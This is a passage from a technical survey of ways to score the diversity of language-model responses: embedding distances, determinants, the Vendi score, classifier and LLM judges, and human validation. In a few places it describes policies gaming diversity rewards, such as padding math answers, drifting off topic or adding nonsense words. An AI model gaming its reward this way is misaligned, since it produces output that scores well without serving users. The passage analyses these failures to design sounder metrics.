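$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}, \qquad \text{cosine distance} = 1 - \cos(a,b)$$

The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so we can treat every embedding as a unit vector.

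### Mean pairwise distance

The simplest score for a set of $k$ responses averages the cosine distance over all pairs:

$$\text{MPD} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

Su and colleagues surveyed 21 embedding-based measures and found this one to be the most commonly used. It has a weakness that matters as soon as someone optimizes it. The squared length of a sum of vectors can't be negative, so for $k$ unit vectors

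$$0 \;\le\; \Big\|\sum_i e_i\Big\|^2 = k + 2\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

The cosines therefore add up to at least $-k/2$. Since there are $k(k-1)/2$ of them, their average is at least $-1/(k-1)$, and the mean distance is at most $k/(k-1)$. For four responses the limit is 1.33.

Any four unit vectors that sum to zero reach this limit. For example, the vectors can point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, with every pair 1.33 apart. Alternatively, two can point one way and two the opposite way. Two of the six pairs then have a distance of 0 and the other four have a distance of 2, which also averages 1.33. Four vectors at right angles to one another score only 1.0. A policy that gives two answers twice each can therefore outscore one that gives four unrelated answers.

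*Measuring Diversity* (2024) sets out three axioms for a reliable diversity measure. Under monotonicity, the score should rise when any pairwise distance grows and the others stay fixed. Under uniqueness, a set with a duplicate should score lower than the same set with a new item in the duplicate's place. Under continuity, the score should change continuously with the distances. Mean pairwise distance violates uniqueness.

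### The determinant as a volume

A determinant measures the set as a whole. We put the cosines of all pairs into a $k \times k$ matrix $L$, with ones on the diagonal. For two responses, the determinant is

$$\det L = 1 - \cos^2(e_1,e_2)$$

For two unit vectors, the determinant of their similarity matrix is the squared area of the parallelogram they span. It is 0 for identical vectors, 0.36 for a cosine of 0.8, and 1 for vectors at right angles. With more vectors, the determinant is the squared volume of the higher-dimensional shape they span. The volume is zero if any vector is a linear combination of the others, so a single exact duplicate reduces the score to zero, however varied the rest of the set is.

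*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* builds a training method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), on this volume. For each prompt $x$, the policy samples $k$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_k$, and training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x,y_i) + \alpha \log\det L\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is a quality score from a reward model and $\alpha$ sets the weight of diversity. When $\alpha = \beta$, the best policy samples groups of responses with probability proportional to the squared volume their embeddings span, after stretching each embedding according to the response's reward and its probability under the starting model. A response can increase this volume by having an embedding that points in a new direction or by having a higher reward.

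When two responses are nearly the same, $\log\det(L)$ approaches minus infinity and outweighs the quality term. DQO therefore uses $\log\det(L+I)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Since the eigenvalues of $L$ add up to $k$, $\det(L+I)$ lies between $k+1$ and $2^k$. For four responses, the range is 5 to 16, so the logarithm can vary by at most 1.16.

Adding the identity matrix also makes the penalty for losing diversity much smaller. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the embeddings of two responses move from right angles to a cosine of 0.8. The plain log-determinant falls by 1.02, but the version with $I$ falls by only 0.17. DQO divides rewards by their observed maximum, so the quality of a response ranges over roughly one point.

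In an ablation on the instruction-following dataset Dolly, replacing $I$ with $0.1\,I$ raised distinct-1 from 0.28 to 0.57 but lowered the average quality score from 6.56 to 3.44. With four responses, this weaker correction widens the gap between the diversity term's minimum and maximum possible values from 1.16 to 5.9. The multiplier on $I$ therefore acts as a second diversity weight, and anyone who reports $\alpha$ should report it too.

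DQO credits each response with the amount by which the log-determinant falls when that response is removed. Suppose three of four responses are "I will go swimming" and the fourth is "I will stay home", with an embedding at right angles to theirs. The full group has $\det(L+I) = 8$. Removing the fourth response leaves 4, so its credit is $\log(8/4) = 0.69$. Removing one of the copies leaves 6, so each copy gets $\log(8/6) = 0.29$.

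### The Vendi score

The determinant is hard to interpret, because few people can tell from a squared volume of 12.7 how varied a set of answers is. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) proposed a measure that can be read as a number of items. The idea comes from ecology, where the effective number of species in a population is the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. Ten equally common species count as ten, but if one of them makes up nearly the whole population, the effective number is close to one.

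Texts don't come with species labels, so the Vendi score uses the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix in place of the shares. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $L/k$, which are never negative and add up to one, then

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Each eigenvalue gives the share of the set that lies along one of $k$ independent directions. The score is 1 if all responses are identical, because one direction has the whole share, and $k$ if their embeddings are all at right angles to each other, because the shares are equal. The formula works with any similarity function that gives no negative eigenvalues and a similarity of 1 between a text and itself, so a user can compare texts by n-gram overlap instead of embeddings.

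Friedman and Dieng mainly criticize average dissimilarity for losing sensitivity as diversity grows. If a large collection is divided equally between two groups that have nothing in common, two randomly chosen items differ half the time. With four such groups they differ 75% of the time, and with eight, 87.5%, so each doubling adds less. The corresponding Vendi scores are 2, 4 and 8.

This table shows all three measures for the answers about Saturday, assuming an encoder gives every pair within a set the same cosine. The cosines are invented, and the scores are calculated from them.

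| Set | Assumed cosine | Mean pairwise distance | $\det(L+I)$ | Vendi score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R (repeats) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| N (noise) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| P (paraphrases) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| C (different content) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.8 | 2.4 |

All three measures rank C highest, as a content metric should, but only because the assumed encoder gives paraphrases similar embeddings. An encoder that gave more weight to the shared words "I will go" could swap the cosines of P and C, and any formula based on those cosines would then rank the two sets wrongly. The Vendi score also differs from the number of plans, giving 1.6 for a set with one plan and 2.4 for a set with three.

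### Four vectors under each measure

The measures disagree more sharply on the arrangements that exposed the fault in mean pairwise distance.

| Four unit vectors | Mean pairwise distance | $\det L$ | $\det(L+I)$ | Vendi score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All identical | 0.00 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Two opposite pairs | 1.33 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Regular simplex | 1.33 | 0 | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| All at right angles | 1.00 | 1 | 16.0 | 4.0 |

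The determinant and the Vendi score rank the two opposite pairs well below the four distinct vectors, but they score the pairs no higher than four identical vectors, even though the set contains two different answers. This happens because opposite vectors lie on the same line and so span no area. For the same reason, turning two vectors from a right angle to opposite directions doubles the distance between them but lowers their Vendi score from 2 to 1, which violates monotonicity.

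A Gaussian kernel, which DQO's developers also tested, avoids this by turning the cosine distance $d$ between unit vectors into a similarity of $e^{-d}$. Opposite vectors then have a similarity of 0.14, and the two opposite pairs get a Vendi score of 1.98. But vectors at right angles now count as partly similar, so four of them score 3.4 instead of 4.

Real text embeddings seldom point in opposite directions, so the fault in mean pairwise distance is milder in practice. Karouzos and colleagues measured averages for Olmo 3 that were all well below 1, the distance between two vectors at a right angle. If no cosine is negative, mean pairwise distance can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when all the vectors are at right angles to each other.

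The fault remains, though. Suppose one policy gives two answers twice each, with a cosine of 0.1 between the two, and another gives four different answers, with a cosine of 0.5 between every pair. The mean distance is 0.60 for the first set and 0.50 for the second, so this metric scores the set with duplicates higher. The Vendi scores are 2.0 and 2.9, and $\det(L+I)$ is 9.0 and 11.8, so both of these score the four different answers higher.

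### Training a model to recommend cities

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* compares the two kinds of reward in a small experiment. The task was to name a city to visit and give a reason, in a fixed data format. One model was trained on the quality reward alone, another on quality plus mean pairwise distance, and the third on quality plus the determinant. The researchers then sampled 100 answers from each model.

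We can summarize the counts with the inverse Simpson index, $1/\sum p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the share of city $i$. It equals $m$ if the answers are split equally among $m$ cities. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to a family whose member of order 2 is $1/\sum\lambda_i^2$. This member equals the inverse Simpson index if two answers have a similarity of 1 when they name the same city and 0 otherwise. The last column gives the expected number of different cities in four answers.

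| Reward | Cities in 100 answers | Effective number | In four answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.06 | 1.1 |
| With mean pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| With determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 3.4 | 2.6 |

Each diversity reward ended the near-total collapse onto Tokyo. The further gain from the determinant is modest. It produced eleven cities instead of four, but seven of the eleven appeared only once in 100 answers, and a user who asks four times would see about 2.6 different cities instead of 2.3.

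The researchers attribute the second model's two dominant cities to the two-cluster fault. The number of cities fits that explanation, but New Orleans and Asheville are both in the American South and seem unlikely to be at opposite ends of an embedding space. The encoder also processed the reasons, which may have differed more than the cities. The experiment used one prompt and one trained model per reward, so it illustrates the argument but can't show how large or reliable the advantage is.

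Sums over pairs remain attractive because they are simple. *DRA-GRPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides each response's reward by one plus the sum of its cosines with the other responses. In a group with three identical answers and one whose embedding is at right angles to theirs, each copy keeps a third of its reward and the different answer keeps its full reward. A wrong answer with a reward of zero gains nothing by being different. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.8% with plain GRPO to 56.7%, and each training step took about 6% longer. The higher accuracy doesn't establish that the solutions became more varied. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the embedding space captures the relevant kind of similarity.

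### Choosing a measure for a response set

Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. For each component of diversity, such as the number of topics, they tested whether a measure correctly ranked five datasets, first with artificial points and then with Wikipedia sentences. Mean pairwise distance's correlation with the true order was about half as high on the sentences as on the artificial points. Graph Entropy did best, with an average correlation of 0.88, and the Vendi score reached 0.77. The log-determinant ranked the artificial datasets perfectly by disparity, but its correlation on the sentences was only 0.24.

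These results don't carry over directly to a handful of responses. Each dataset contained 10,000 sentences, but the embeddings had only 384 dimensions, so at most 384 of them could be linearly independent. The volume of the full set is therefore exactly zero, and the log-determinant depends on a small correction term. A set of four or ten responses is well below the 384-vector limit.

Graph Entropy has the opposite problem. It won the benchmark, but its formula is unsuitable for small sets. For each text, it divides the distances to all other texts by their sum and takes the entropy of the result, then adds up these entropies. The division removes the overall scale of the distances. If the responses in each set are equally far apart, as in the invented cosines above, N, P and C all score 2.08, and near-copies with a nonsense word attached would count as fully diverse.

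Su and colleagues recommend Chamfer Distance for detecting the number of categories. It averages each text's distance to its nearest neighbour, so it drops to zero if every response has an exact copy, whether the set contains two different answers or fifty.

Some newer measures start from axioms or geometry. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) proves that its measure satisfies monotonicity, uniqueness and continuity for points in Euclidean space. *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (Ba, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) grows a ball around every point and records each size at which separate clusters merge. It sums the squares of these sizes, so well-separated points score high. With straight-line distances, the measure ranks the four arrangements sensibly. Identical vectors score zero, and scores rise from the opposite pairs to the vectors at right angles to the simplex.

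Both measures ignore exact duplicates by design. This is useful for measuring the range of a dataset, but it hides when a set of responses has collapsed onto a few answers. If all answers naming the same city were identical, 97 recommendations of Tokyo and 3 of New York would score the same as one of each. The Vendi score, by contrast, is 1.14 for the first set and 2 for the second if the two cities count as completely dissimilar.

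A user with a set of good reference texts can measure coverage instead of spread. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the embeddings of the new texts must move to match those of the references. Fidelity depends on the distance from each new text to its nearest reference. Diversity depends on the extra movement needed to cover all the references evenly. Suppose the references are swimming, shopping and staying home, each at a distance of 1 from the others. Set C scores 1 on both measures. Set R has a fidelity of 1 but a diversity of only 0.37, because all its texts match the same reference.

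The diversity and fidelity scores must be read together. Three copies of the same fact about volcanoes, equally far from every reference, would get a perfect diversity score of 1, because the distance needed to cover all the references is no greater than the distance to the nearest one. If they were at a distance of 1 from each reference, their fidelity score would be 0.22.

For a small response set without references, the Vendi score is probably the safest default among these measures. It accounts for duplicates and distances, and its values have a fixed meaning on a scale from 1 to $k$. Friedman and Dieng point out that quality still needs a separate check.

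### What encoders miss or overweight

All the measures so far use distances between embeddings, which depend on the encoder. Su and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia test with other encoders and found that how well a measure performed could change. With one encoder, mean pairwise distance was weak at detecting both the number of topics and their balance. With a second it was reasonable at both, and with a third it was strong only on balance. When they used an encoder trained to recognize writing style, the measures failed to detect differences in meaning. A diversity score from embeddings is therefore incomplete without the name of the encoder, and scores from different encoders aren't comparable.

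DQO's results look less sensitive to the choice of encoder. Training with three different encoders gave distinct-4 scores of 0.69, 0.72 and 0.68 on Dolly. But the metrics in that comparison all count overlapping words or phrases, so they show only that the wording was about equally varied. The choice of encoder may still have affected the range of content.

Text embeddings often fail to separate a sentence from its negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that *I go to school* and *I do not go to school* get similar embeddings despite their opposite meanings. In a harder test, *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) checked whether encoders place a headline about a polar bear study and obesity closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. Most of the general-purpose encoders it compared did not. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple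 Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) found that the encoder GTE-large-en-v1.5 rated a reference answer and its negation as highly similar.

These demonstrations use only a few sentences, so they don't measure how often the error occurs in a typical response set. They do show that a policy could get a lower diversity reward for two incompatible plans, "I will go swimming" and "I will not go swimming", than for two wordings of the first plan. On prompts that ask for opinions or predictions, where the important difference may be a single "not", embedding dispersion could miss most of the disagreement.

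The likely cause is that subject matter dominates the embedding. Two sentences about school share nearly all their content words, and in ordinary text, sentences with that much overlap usually are related. Embeddings have a similar problem with degrees of certainty. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* compares "Global warming is real" with sentences on the same topic that express more or less confidence, and describes standard encoders as insensitive to such hedging. It addresses this by training the encoder further on groups of sentences, written by a language model, that teach it to separate these cases.

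Encoders do well on tests like the Wikipedia benchmark because they are sensitive to topic, and the categories in those tests are topics. In a response set, though, the prompt fixes the topic, and the user wants variety within it. If changing the subject moves an embedding further than giving a different answer on the same subject, training a policy to increase embedding spread rewards it for drifting off topic.

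Small but decisive differences are harder to detect in longer text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) took a long sentence about a grant programme and inserted "very well". The encoder SONAR gave the two versions a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98, even though their meanings now differed more.

Averaging has a similar effect on longer texts. Wang and colleagues, for example, embed a document by averaging its sentence embeddings. Suppose two answers have ten sentences each, and nine sentences in each answer all share one embedding. The tenth is at right angles to those nine and to the other answer's tenth sentence. The cosine between the averages is 81/82, so the cosine distance is only 0.012. If the tenth sentence gives the recommendation and the other nine are preamble, two answers with different recommendations will score as almost identical.

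Encoders also have a maximum input length. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 truncates text after 256 tokens. DQO used this encoder on Dolly, where responses could run to 512 tokens, so the diversity reward may not have reflected the second half of the longest ones. Some encoders accept 8,192 tokens, but averaging can still dilute a short, important passage. Su and colleagues tested only single sentences and leave open whether their rankings hold for paragraphs or documents.

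How encoders behave on text unlike their training data is less well studied. An encoder returns a vector for any string, including "I will go swimming florp", with no indication that the string makes no sense. Its training on pairs of ordinary sentences doesn't determine where that vector should be. Optimization can push a policy toward strings whose vectors happen to be far from the others, as it did when DQO's policy padded its answers to school mathematics problems. Before training, a developer can test which bad responses the metric would reward by embedding examples such as random words, off-topic facts and padded copies alongside good responses.

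## Using a language model or classifier to count different meanings

Embedding metrics infer differences in meaning from distances, which often depend more on the subject than on the answer. Researchers can instead use a language model or trained classifier to judge whether responses differ in meaning. Some judges compare two responses at a time, some assign each response to a category, and some rate a whole response set. Any of these methods can separate the three plans in set C from the rewordings in set P, provided the judge's standard for "same" and "different" matches the user's.

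### Grouping responses into equivalence classes

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Otherwise, they call the responses functionally equivalent, as with two stories that have the same plot but different character names. Their benchmark has 1,100 prompts to which people would give varied answers, such as "Tell me a riddle". The team wrote 100 of these and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT.

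To automate the test, they labelled 1,100 pairs of model responses by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier sorts a set of responses into equivalence classes by comparing each new response with one randomly chosen member of every existing class. The response joins the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does. The number of classes among $k$ responses is called distinct$_k$, which is unrelated to distinct-n. With a perfect classifier, sets R and P have one class each and set C has three.

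Zhang and colleagues drew ten independent responses per prompt from each of 20 models. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 classes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B averaged 6.74. When they instead kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, the three models tested this way roughly matched the diversity of eight human writers.

Class counts can detect a loss of different meanings that n-gram counts miss because the wording stays varied. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on a quality reward alone. The number of classes in ten responses fell from 5.28 to 2.08, while the share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%.

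But the classifier makes many mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report 79% accuracy on the 100 pairs they held out, but 71% in an appendix, with the same F1 score (a measure that combines missed matches and false ones). Even if 79% is correct, the margin of error with 100 pairs is about eight percentage points either way. They don't report how often two people agree on equivalence, so we can't tell how much better a classifier could do.

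Such errors can distort the count. If the classifier were wrong about one pair in five, independently and equally often in both directions, ten responses with the same meaning would average 2.0 classes, and ten with different meanings would average 5.5. Real errors can't follow this pattern exactly, since Llama-3.2-1B scored above 5.5. Still, a count near 2 may come from a model that is giving one answer in several wordings.

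### Counting only useful answers

A class count gives a bad answer the same credit as a good one. The effective semantic diversity of Shypula and colleagues avoids this with a yes-or-no test of validity. Zhang and colleagues use a graded version. They model a user who, after each response, asks for another with probability $p$, and they give credit only to responses that start a new class:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, n_i\, u_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p^{\,i-1}}{1+p+\dots+p^{\,k-1}}$$

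Here $n_i$ is 1 if response $i$ belongs to a class that has not appeared before and 0 otherwise, and $u_i$ is a reward model's quality score from 1 to 10. With $p = 0.8$, the value they use, the weights $w_i$ for three responses are 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. If every response has a quality of 8, set C scores 8.0 and set P scores 3.3, because only the first response in P counts.

A different model ranks first when the score includes quality. Llama-3.2-1B had the most classes of all 20 models but a utility of only 2.81. Gemma-2-2b had fewer classes (5.66) but the highest utility, at 4.63. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times would have a utility of 2.24, so a model can score between 2 and 3, as many of the larger models did, with very little variety.

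### A score for each response

A class count describes the whole set, but a training reward needs a score for each response. In DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), the training method of Li and colleagues, the score of response $y_i$ in a group of $n$ is

$$\text{Div}(y_i) = \frac{\text{number of other responses that differ from } y_i \text{ in meaning}}{n-1}$$

The paper's printed formula averages a classifier output that equals 1 for equivalent responses, so taken literally, it would reward repetition. The paper's worked example instead counts the responses that differ, as above.

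For the answers about Saturday, a classifier that recognizes paraphrases gives these results:

| Set | Equivalence classes | Score of each response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R (repeats) | 1 | 0 |
| P (paraphrases) | 1 | 0 |
| C (different content) | 3 | 1 |
| N (noise), if the classifier ignores the nonsense word | 1 | 0 |
| N (noise), if the classifier counts it as a difference | 3 | 1 |

If the classifier treats "florp" and "zindle" as differences in meaning, N gets the same score as C. The accuracy figures come from ordinary model responses, so we can't use them to predict whether this will happen. A developer has to test such cases separately. DARLING multiplies this score by a quality score to get the policy's reward, and the quality score should also lower the reward for nonsense.

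Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the *NoveltyBench* labels, using a model that accepts longer inputs. It reached 78% accuracy on held-out pairs, and the sample is too small to distinguish that from 79%. They also tested GPT-4o and o1-mini on the same task, and both agreed with the human labels less often than the small classifiers did. This may be because the classifiers learned how the annotators judged equivalence from 1,000 examples, while the larger models were given only a short written definition.

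### Labelling each response by category

For some tasks, developers can name in advance the ways responses should differ. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) does this for stories. In its method, DivLM, a judge assigns each story one of nine genres, one of three tones (humorous, somber or neutral) and one of three styles (descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy). The judge also lists the story's named entities, such as characters.

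For each attribute, the score measures how evenly the labels are spread over the group. Ten stories can't divide equally among three tones, so the ideal split is 4, 3 and 3. If $\xi$ stories in the group share a story's tone, its score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\min(|\xi-3|,\ |\xi-4|)}{6}$$

where 6 is the largest possible deviation from the ideal. A further penalty applies if too many tones have the same ideal count. In a 4–4–2 split, for example, each story in the two larger groups loses a third of a point.

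This evenness score equals DARLING's share of differing responses when there are as many categories as responses. The two measures behave differently when there are few categories, as a comparison for tone shows. In each cell, the scores for stories in the most common tone come first.

| Stories per tone | DivLM evenness score | Share of other stories with a different tone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10–0–0 | 0 | 0 |
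| 9–1–0 | 0.17, 0.67 | 0.11, 1 |
| 5–5–0 | 0.83, 0.83 | 0.56, 0.56 |
| 5–4–1 | 0.83, 1, 0.67 | 0.56, 0.67, 1 |
| 4–3–3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.67, 0.78, 0.78 |

When nine of the ten stories share a tone, both scores are higher for the odd one out. But if two tones cover nine stories and the tenth introduces the third, giving a 5–4–1 split, the tenth story gets the lowest evenness score because its tone's count is furthest from the ideal. The formula can therefore discourage a policy from adding a missing category.

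The evenness score can also rank sets in the wrong order. A 5–5–0 split averages 0.83, while a 4–4–2 split, which includes all three tones, averages 0.70 because of the penalty. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also report coverage, the share of categories that appear at all, which ranks the two splits correctly. By that measure, their training raised the average number of genres in ten Llama-3.1-8B stories from 1.9 to 3.4.

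Names have no fixed list of categories, so they need another formula. If a story contains a set of names $Q$, and $g(\nu)$ of the $G$ stories in the group contain the name $\nu$, the score is

$$R_{\text{ne}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{\nu\in Q}\frac{g(\nu)-1}{G-1}\right)^{h}$$

The exponent $h$, set to 5, increases the penalty for repetition. A story with four names, one of which appears in all ten stories, scores $0.75^5 = 0.24$. Adding four unique names would raise the score to 0.51, so the formula rewards longer casts. A model trained on it used 62 different names per ten stories, up from 28. Capping the number of names that count in the average brought this down to 26, and the number of repeated names fell from 4.7 to 1.5.

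Category labels can capture differences that embeddings miss. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos replaced the category reward with cosine distance between embeddings, the average distance between stories rose from 0.125 to 0.230, but the style score, which measures how evenly the stories' styles are spread, fell from 0.291 to 0.237.

They checked the judge against human labels on 100 stories. It agreed with people 89.86% of the time, compared with 91.63% agreement between people. Those averages include four quality labels, such as whether the story is complete, on which agreement is easier. The figures for the three diversity labels are lower:

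| Label | Judge and humans | Between humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genre | 82.7% | 80.6% |
| Tone | 81.7% | 84.6% |
| Style | 91.7% | 89.3% |
| Average | 85.37% | 84.83% |

The judge does about as well as a person on these labels. Its slight lead is probably because it is compared with the combined human verdict, while each person is compared with another person. The percentages also include agreement by chance, which can be high with only three labels if one is common. There is no agreement figure for named entities.

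### Rating a whole response set

A judge can also read all the responses together and rate how varied they are. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* uses GPT-4o-mini this way to evaluate models trained with DQO. This approach needs no list of categories, and the judge can detect patterns across many responses, such as a shared structure, that pairwise comparisons might miss.

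A single score doesn't show which differences the judge counted. GPT-4o-mini rated DQO's responses as much more diverse than the baseline's, and the researchers take this as evidence of greater variety in meaning. But a judge that gave weight to phrasing or layout could give a similar rating, and might rate set P as more diverse than set C. To find out what the judge counts, a researcher can test it on sets like P and C, where form and content diversity differ by design, or ask it to list the distinct answers before scoring them.

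The researchers compared the judge with people on 18 prompts. For each prompt, people saw four responses from the DQO model and four from the baseline, in random order, and rated which set was more diverse on a scale from 0 to 1. Both the people and the judge consistently favoured DQO. Their agreement is only limited support for the judge, because a judge that always favoured DQO would also have agreed with people on most prompts. A stronger check would include many cases where people find the baseline more diverse.

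### How fine the distinctions should be

Pairwise judges and category labels can both distinguish meanings more or less finely, and that choice can determine the score. Li and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking for one website to buy a leather wallet. After DARLING training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct recommended Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. The first Bellroy answer mentions slim designs and a three-year warranty, and the second mentions the range of styles and details about tanning. A metric could count the two as the same answer because they recommend the same brand, or as different answers because they describe it differently.

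If only the shop matters, there are three classes. Fossil and Coach each score 1, and the two Bellroy answers each score 2/3. If answers with different reasons also count as different, there are four classes and every response scores 1. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct. But the user had asked for a single suggestion without the thought process, so classifying by shop alone seems right for this prompt. A user comparing the merits of one shop might prefer to count different reasons separately.

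The grain also matters for training, because at the finer grain a policy can raise its score by giving new reasons for the same recommendation, which is easier than finding another good shop. When asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, the same model gave 53 in two of four responses, each time with a different remark about how it had generated the number. Counting these as two different answers would hide a repetition that the user cares about.

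Published methods differ on whether changing the characters' names makes a story different. Zhang and colleagues count two stories that differ only in those names as one, while the named-entity score of Solati Dehkordi and Lampos gives full credit for the change. Someone who wants new plots should leave that component out, but it might be the only one wanted for generating practice texts for a program that recognizes names.

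Li and colleagues needed another definition for mathematics, since correct solutions to a problem share their final answer. They asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct whether pairs of solutions used different strategies, and trained a classifier on its answers. The instructions drew rather fine distinctions, since solutions with the same general approach could also count as different if they diverged in crucial intermediate steps. The classifier reached 89% accuracy on 200 held-out pairs, but this measures agreement with Llama, so it can't be compared with the 78% above, which measures agreement with people.

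### Inconsistent verdicts and order effects

Sorting responses into classes assumes that equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. A classifier that judges each pair separately can violate this. For example, given "I will go swimming", "Heading to the pool" and "Sunbathing by the pool", it might match the vague second response with both of the others but judge the first and third to be different.

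The number of classes in *NoveltyBench* then depends on order and chance. If the sunbathing answer comes last, the other two already share a class. The classifier compares the sunbathing answer with one of them at random, so the result is one class or two, with equal probability. If the vague answer comes last, there are always two classes. Shuffling the responses several times and averaging the counts would reduce this variation.

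DARLING's score depends on how the developer handles the conflict. With the raw pairwise verdicts, swimming and sunbathing score 1/2 each and the vague answer scores 0. If the developer merges every chain of matches into one class, all three score 0. Li and colleagues describe both an average over pairs and a grouping into clusters, so developers should state which one they use. Shypula and colleagues don't face this problem with programs, because if program A gives the same outputs as B, and B the same as C, then A gives the same outputs as C.

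The order of the two responses in a pair can also matter. Li and colleagues asked language model judges whether the second response would give the reader substantially new information compared with the first. "I will go swimming at the lake with my sister" adds information to "I will go swimming", but the reverse isn't true. A judge that follows the instruction correctly could therefore give opposite verdicts on the same pair, depending on the order. Asking in both orders exposes such cases but doubles the number of judgments. The developer must then decide whether one verdict of "different" is enough to count the pair as different.

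### Context length and cost

A judge can only compare the text that fits into its input. The original *NoveltyBench* classifier accepts 512 tokens, while Li and colleagues let the policy write up to 1,024 tokens per response. If two long answers differed only near the end, the original classifier would not detect the difference. Their replacement accepts 8,192 tokens, enough for both responses in full. However, they evaluated the trained models with the original classifier, on responses of up to 4,096 tokens, so their reported class counts may reflect only the opening part of longer answers.

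The computation required depends on how many judgments the method needs and how much work each one takes. A group of $k$ responses has $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, or 28 for the groups of eight in DARLING. A training step with 32 prompts therefore needs 896 comparisons, or twice as many if the judge compares each pair in both orders. To assign category labels, the judge processes each response only once, though it may have to produce several labels each time. A small classifier produces its output in a single pass, whereas a language model that explains its reasoning has to generate the explanation token by token.

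An embedding reward takes much less compute, since the encoder processes each response once and the remaining arithmetic is trivial. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, training steps took between 21 and 41 seconds without the diversity reward. Adding it changed the average step time by between −0.6 and +1.5 seconds across four tasks.

Rating a whole set takes one call to the judge, so this method is attractive for evaluation. To use the rating as a training reward, though, a developer has to divide it among the responses. They could remove each response in turn and measure how far the rating falls, as DQO does with the determinant, but a group of ten would then need eleven calls per prompt. Inconsistencies between the judge's ratings could also be larger than the effect of removing one response.

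## Checking a metric against human judgments

A diversity score is useful only if it rises when a set of responses becomes more varied in the way the user cares about. Researchers usually test metrics of text quality against human ratings, which they treat as the standard. But Tevet and Berant knew of no thorough study of whether people can rate diversity reliably, so they designed tests in which how the texts were produced determines the right answer. They gave these tests to both human raters and automatic metrics.

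### Tests with a known answer

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a parameter that controls one aspect of diversity.
2. Have a model or a person write response sets for many prompts at different values of the parameter.
3. Score each set with the metric.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the scores and the parameter.

Spearman's correlation is 1 if the scores put the sets in the same order as the parameter does, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A high value shows only that the metric detects the aspect the parameter controls. For example, if the parameter is the number of different sentiments in a set of film reviews, a high correlation shows that the metric detects changes in sentiment, but not that it detects changes in topic.

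Tevet and Berant used three tasks: writing the last sentence of a short story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing the first three words of a line from a film.

The parameter in the first test was temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a language model's choice of each token. At each of 100 temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, a model produced sets of ten responses for ten different prompts. Crowd workers rated 200 of these sets per task. One prompt is a story in which John smells burning, sees a fire next door and calls the authorities. At a temperature of 0.25, seven of the model's ten endings are "It was a fire." At 1.1, only two are, but the others include "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was" and "It was a scary meal for wet clothes."

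In the second test, the parameter was the instruction given to human writers. Workers wrote five-response sets in pairs, one with different content (like A in the first section) and one made of paraphrases (like B). Each task had 100 sets of each kind. Other workers gave each set ten diversity ratings.

The table shows the correlations for both tests. The distinct-n score is the average for n from 1 to 5. The score for Sentence-BERT, an encoder, is based on the average cosine similarity between pairs of responses.

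| Score | Temperature: stories | Temperature: replies | Temperature: film lines | Content: stories | Content: replies | Content: film lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
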